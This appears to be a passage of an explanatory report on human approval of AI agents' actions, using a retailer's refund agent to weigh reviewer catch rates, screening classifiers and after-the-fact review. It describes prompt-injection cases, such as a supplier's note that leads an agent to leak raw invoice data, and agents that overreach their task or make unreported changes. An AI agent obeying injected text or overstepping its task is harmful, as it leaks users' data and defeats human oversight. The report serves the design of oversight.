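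So the approval software should build the top part of the screen from the stored call and fresh queries to the source systems. It should also choose the evidence by rule, such as fetching the payment and delivery records for every refund above the balance, whether or not the agent considered them relevant. If the agent chose the links, they could all lead to genuine records and still omit the one that matters. The agencies similarly advise cross-validating agents' reports against system logs, using several independent monitoring systems.

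The summary is still useful for facts that the payment records don't contain. For example, a manager deciding on a goodwill refund wants to know that the customer has written four times and is furious. The summary belongs at the bottom with a label, as plain text with no working links, since a customer's message could contain a link meant for the manager.

### What official guidance and law require

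The six agencies' guidance, published in May 2026, recommends that agents always get human approval before high-impact actions, and that companies add checkpoints before actions where an error would be serious, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records. If an agent asks to delete logs or audit records, the request should stay in quarantine until a person reviews and approves it. For the retailer, that person shouldn't be the manager whose approvals are in those logs. In uncertain situations, the agent should stop and escalate to a human reviewer by default.

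The guidance doesn't specify who should approve a call, how quickly they should answer, or what happens if nobody does, though running a high-impact call without an answer would clearly contradict it. It also advises using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is more cautious than many companies will like. An agent that pays out money arguably goes beyond that limit already.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules internationally, now also recommends that banks define in advance which risks oblige an agent to get human approval, according to The AZB's *FSB Calls for Stronger Human Oversight of Agentic AI in Financial Sector*. In the same guidance, the board dropped a draft recommendation to treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned that they may interpret goals in unexpected ways. A bank that gave each agent a line manager would still need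 to define those risks.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but it covers less than people often assume. European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text on human oversight, which applies to high-risk AI systems. Their providers must make it possible for the people in charge to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
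- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

The article does not impose a general duty to approve each action in advance. Its closest rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum work.

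These duties don't apply yet, because the European Union postponed them in an amending regulation of July 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in the sensitive areas listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by then comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is public authorities' systems, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

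The refund agent is probably not a high-risk system. *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, sets out the eight areas of Annex III. They include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and law enforcement, but not ordinary retail refunds. If the retailer also used an agent to screen job applicants, that agent could well be high-risk. Adding a human approver wouldn't change its classification, since a provider can't avoid the high-risk class through human oversight alone, as the law firm Hogan Lovells points out.

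The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a company that uses a high-risk system to keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. The company must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A night clerk with an "Approve" button would not meet that standard if she had never learned to recognize a false claim, or if her supervisor expected her to clear the queue by morning regardless of what was in it.

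## How well people judge held calls

A clerk with the right training and authority can still approve a bad refund. A hold helps only if the approver has information or judgement that the rule lacks, pays attention to the case, and can refuse the call. Otherwise, it delays the customer without protecting anyone.

Of the 21 agent products examined in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026), 15 ask a person to approve actions while the agent works. Much of the evidence on how well people judge these requests comes from coding agents, where the approver is the programmer who set the task. A manager who reviews refunds as part of her job may do better or worse.

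### Are people indispensable?

Wang and colleagues think so, for five reasons:

1. A request such as "fix this bug" is too vague to check an agent's actions against.
2. Some of the missing information exists only in the user's head, so a better model couldn't supply it.
3. A model that guards another model can fall for the same malicious text.
4. A person who writes a rule or approves an action states her intent directly, so nobody has to infer it.
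5. The companies that build agents have all kept people involved. None of the 21 products used a model to check actions against the user's intent.

The fifth reason is out of date because the count dates from April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check, which OpenAI released that month. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that another such check is the default for most subscribers to the company's coding agent.

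The second reason is the strongest, as the extra $30 on O-17 illustrates. It supports asking a person for some input, but not asking her about every call. Wang and colleagues' example of direct expression is a rule that lets an agent read one folder, and a person writes that rule once.

They also think approval works badly at present. One request to tidy up some code can set off dozens of prompts, and the programmer either clicks through them or chooses "always allow", which permanently widens the agent's permissions. Wang and colleagues compare this approval fatigue to how users respond to browser security warnings, which they say users click through over 90% of the time. The study they cite for that figure is about alarms in security operations centres, so it doesn't support the claim.

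The older research on warnings is more mixed. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) recount in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* that few phone users read or understood permission screens, and that people accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. But the effect of browser warnings depended strongly on their design. According to research on automation bias, an explanation can make people rely too much on a machine unless it also makes the machine's answer easier to check.

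### What a 97% approval rate shows

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of the agent's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle such prompts. About 48% said they read them carefully, 21% said they approve by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time.

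A 97% approval rate alone doesn't show whether people review calls carefully. If 3% of the calls are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 97%, but so does someone who refuses 3% at random and catches only 3% of the bad ones. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans their agent proposes. They may read plans more closely, or a plan may contain more to disagree with than a routine command does.

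The same problem appears in the retailer's queue. Suppose 5% of its 80 daily holds are bad and the approver catches 60% of those:

80 × 0.05 = 4 bad calls

4 × 0.60 = 2.4 caught

4 − 2.4 = 1.6 approved

That is about 48 bad refunds in a 30-day month. If she also wrongly refuses 2% of the 76 good calls, she approves about 95% of the queue, the same share as an approver who made no mistakes. Telling the two approvers apart requires knowing which calls were bad.

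### Does the approver know enough?

Hossain and colleagues tested how much people's judgment of a held call depends on what the screen shows. In one of their cases, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the violation.

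Eighty volunteers each judged 12 actions, half of them bad. Each of four groups saw a different screen:

| What the reviewer saw | Bad actions approved | Good actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, linked, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

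Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The last screen, which only reorganised those facts, lowered bad approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. It also didn't help with violations that depended on a link across several earlier steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 of these with the last screen, the same as with the screen before it.

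With the best screen, reviewers would let through about one bad refund a day among the retailer's 80 holds, compared with 2.2 with the short description. They would also refuse about 11 good refunds, up from about 6. Both estimates are rough, because people who see bad cases half the time probably refuse more readily than people who rarely see one.

Real prompts often resemble the short description. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of those, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. A user who approves `python3 setup.py`, for instance, authorizes whatever code is in that script.

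How accurately people judge calls depends on what counts as a mistake, and information alone doesn't settle that. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Of the 34, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Yan counted both as overreach because neither was part of the task, but some participants may have wanted the phone call. Before a retailer can measure how well its managers judge held calls, it has to write down when a refund above the balance is justified.

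### Does she pay attention?

In the largest experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use its coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew somebody was evaluating them but not why. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's classifier, a language model that screens each call, blocked 89% of the same commands.

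Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Anthropic sells the classifier, and the testers had no code of their own at risk. Still, the overall refusal rate of 13.6% is so low that these objections are unlikely to explain all of it. The result applies more to people interrupted by prompts during other work than to people whose job is to review.

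People who review more deliberately also miss a lot. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each work on six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't detect, and the instructions warned that passing those tests didn't guarantee correct code. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the code's correctness 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking approvers how sure they are would therefore reveal little about whether they are right.

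Time spent on a task was a better sign of success. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Beginners in the programming language resolved 17% of the defects and advanced programmers resolved 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. For the retailer, this suggests choosing approvers for their knowledge of refunds rather than of the agent.

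Seeing an obvious failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. When a hidden defect came directly after a task with a visible failure, participants resolved it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they resolved it in 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Deception through an agent is also hard to notice. *Are You Sure?* (2026) tested 303 people and found widespread susceptibility to it. The paper recommends warnings that interrupt the user and checks that take little effort.

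### Can she refuse?

There is less evidence on how deadlines affect these decisions. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that they wouldn't read anything the agent produced if they had three hours to deliver. A manager whose boss wants the queue of held calls empty by five o'clock is in a similar position. Participants in the experiments had no boss pressing them to finish, so the results may overstate how readily people refuse calls at work.

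A refusal also has to affect what the agent does next. Another programmer refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The programmer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. The retailer's approval screen could have separate buttons for "not this amount" and "nothing more on this order", and the gate would enforce whichever one the manager presses.

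### Measuring the catch rate with planted cases

These experiments would give the retailer very different forecasts. With four bad calls a day, the measured catch rates imply:

| Reviewers | Bad cases in the test | Caught | Bad calls approved per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 1 per session | 13.6% | 3.5 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, hidden defects | 2 of 6 tasks, plus 2 with visible failures | 39% | 2.4 |
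| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45% | 2.2 |
| Yan, approving every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 1.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, best screen | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 1.0 |

The rate was lowest in the experiment where bad cases were rarest, which is consistent with people stopping looking for what they seldom find. But the people and tasks also differed between experiments, so the table can't show how much of the gap is due to rarity.

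The retailer needs its own figure, which it can get by planting bad refunds in the queue. A tester creates a fictitious order with a known fault, such as a destination account that belongs to somebody else, and the gate holds the refund like any other. The approver's screen must not reveal the test, and the payment program must block the payment if she approves it. Including some good but unusual refunds would also measure how often she refuses wrongly.

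Suppose she catches 12 of 20. The estimate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 39% to 78%, so the retailer might be approving anywhere from 0.9 to 2.4 bad refunds a day. With 120 caught out of 200, the interval narrows to about 53% to 67%. Narrowing it to five points either way takes about 370 tests, or six months at two a day. If four approvers split the first 20 tests evenly, each gets five, which is too few to tell much about any one of them.

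Planting more tests gives an answer sooner but changes what the approver expects. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) added unnecessary data to 5 of its 20 permission questions. That is reasonable in a survey, but a manager who knows that a quarter of her queue is fake will work differently. Results from planted tests also apply only to the kinds of fault the tester thought of. To find other kinds, someone should recheck a random sample of approved refunds against the payment and delivery records.

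Tests can train people as well as measure them. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their code had done. Participants resolved 28% of hidden defects before this feedback and 51% after it, although practice may explain some of the gain. Telling an approver the same day that she missed a planted refund takes little effort and is fairer than saving the results for her annual review.

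*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests also recording how often people approve without opening the available evidence. This is easy to log and needs no planted cases, but it doesn't show whether a reviewer who opened the payment record understood it.

### Fewer holds and grouped review

Sending an overloaded approver fewer calls saves her time, but she may also catch fewer bad ones. Suppose the retailer stops holding the 40 calls least likely to be bad, and one of the day's four bad calls is among them. She used to catch 2.4 of the four on average, a rate of 60%. At the same rate she catches 1.8 of the remaining three, so the retailer saves two hours of her time a day but lets through 0.6 more bad refunds. To still catch 2.4, she would have to raise her rate to 80%. The change may well be worthwhile under the cost formula even if she stays at 60%, but the retailer shouldn't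 count on her attention improving by itself. In Yan's experiment, people who got 10 prompts instead of 18 blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than those who decided on everything.

Grouping similar holds keeps them all in the queue but makes patterns visible. Six refunds can each look ordinary until a reviewer sees them together and is alarmed that they all go to one new bank account. Grouping the steps of one task could also expose cases like the auditor's file. A button that approves a whole group at once is dangerous because a reviewer can easily overlook one bad refund among 19 good ones. Requiring a decision on each line, with the unusual lines at the top, is safer. Grouping also delays early requests, which have to wait for the later ones.

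### A second reviewer

If two people review each call and each independently misses 40% of bad calls, both will miss 16% of them. The retailer would approve 0.64 bad refunds a day instead of 1.6. Reviewing would take eight hours a day instead of four, and if either person can refuse a call, wrong refusals would roughly double.

Two reviewers can't be expected to err independently, since they see the same screen and find the same cases hard. Anthropic's experiment gives a rough idea of the size of the problem if the classifier is treated as one reviewer and the human tester as the other. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked (137 of 937), but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). Adding the human to the classifier raised the total caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

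Hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second helps, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends also hiding the agent's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. The extra hours for a second reviewer would still be hard to justify for most of the 80 holds. They make more sense for a handful of large refunds, with reviewers from different departments who look at different records.

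### A model that screens first

OpenAI's Auto-review lets a second model decide on actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. In an illustration from internal use, Trębacz and colleagues follow 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment where the agent may act freely. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user, but the second model approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, so three cases reached the user.

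A person could manage three prompts but could not read 720 with care. The important figure is the number of bad actions among the 713. On artificial test cases, Auto-review denied 90.3% of actions that went too far in pursuit of the user's goal and 99.3% of actions in three categories of prompt-injection attack. An earlier version of Anthropic's classifier did worse on real cases, letting through 17% of 52 actions that employees had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The classifier usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. On ordinary traffic, it blocked only 0.4% of harmless calls.

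Like any model judge, the screening model may be misled by the same text that misleads the agent. Anthropic reduces this risk by showing the classifier only the user's messages and the calls, without the agent's explanations or the tool results. This works for a programmer, whose messages are the best evidence of what she wants, but not for a customer who makes up a claim. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers misled Auto-review into approving actions it should have stopped, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee.

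People can also approve calls that a screen was right to hold. In one of Yan's conditions, a model checked each action first and referred all seven cases of overreach to participants, who approved 46% of them. The commercial products avoid this by letting the model block a call itself. The retailer could do the same for clear violations of a written rule. Both Anthropic and Wang and colleagues still want a person involved when the stakes are high, which is reasonable if that person is less hurried than Anthropic's testers were.

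### Turning approvals into rules

If a manager has approved the same kind of refund thirty times, software could offer to stop asking. Coding agents already make this kind of offer, and the rules people accept are often far too broad. Among active users of Anthropic's command-line tool in June 2026, 5% had a rule allowing any shell command. Another 43% had rules allowing any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Trębacz and colleagues found similar Python rules inside OpenAI. Anthropic now ignores such rules while its classifier is on.

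Salerno and colleagues object that repeated approval may show fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. A rule learned from those approvals would keep repeating careless decisions. Wang and colleagues mention a system that predicts users' decisions with 85.1% accuracy, but accuracy is a poor measure here because a program that always predicts "approve" is right 97% of the time where people approve 97% of requests.

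People asked to write rules in advance may still put off the decision. Yan had 35 participants choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the prompts came, they approved 67% of the overreach, compared with 40% among people who had written no rules. Perhaps having set a rule made them feel protected. The comparison is imperfect, because the "never" rules had already removed some actions from the prompts and because Yan recruited extra participants for this group alone.

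A rule should therefore be narrow and based on checked outcomes. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) presents a system that turns an approval into a rule limited to a particular tool and range of arguments, though only 16 people tried it. Before accepting a rule based on thirty approved refunds, the retailer should check how all thirty turned out. Even if all were good, the true share of bad refunds could be almost 10%, so the rule needs a cap on the total and an end date.

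### Reviewing after the fact

Some of these calls don't need a human decision before they run. Anthropic's classifier skips edits to files inside the programmer's own project, because version control lets anyone inspect and reverse them later. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers and found that they oversee agents in four ways: reviewing the work afterwards, setting limits beforehand, planning together with the agent and watching it work.

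For the retailer, unspent store credit is the natural candidate for review after the agent acts. The customer gets the credit at once, and the reviewer can check it on a quiet afternoon instead of at the lunchtime peak. By then she may have new information, such as the warehouse's scan of the returned parcel. She can also compare a whole day's credits and notice if one customer has claimed four times.

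Reviewing work after it is done doesn't make people more attentive. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed most of the hidden defects in finished work. A tool that finds errors faster may not fix this. Hossain and colleagues report that the tool in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) did so but also increased false confidence. Reviewers also need a complete log. In TechRadar's opinion piece *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, a network company's technology chief describes an agent that repairs a fault but makes three other changes that the person reviewing its work in the morning never hears about.

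The reviewer also has to check each credit before the customer spends it. If she checks credits every morning, the retailer can make each one usable from noon on the day after it is issued, so she can still cancel a bad one.
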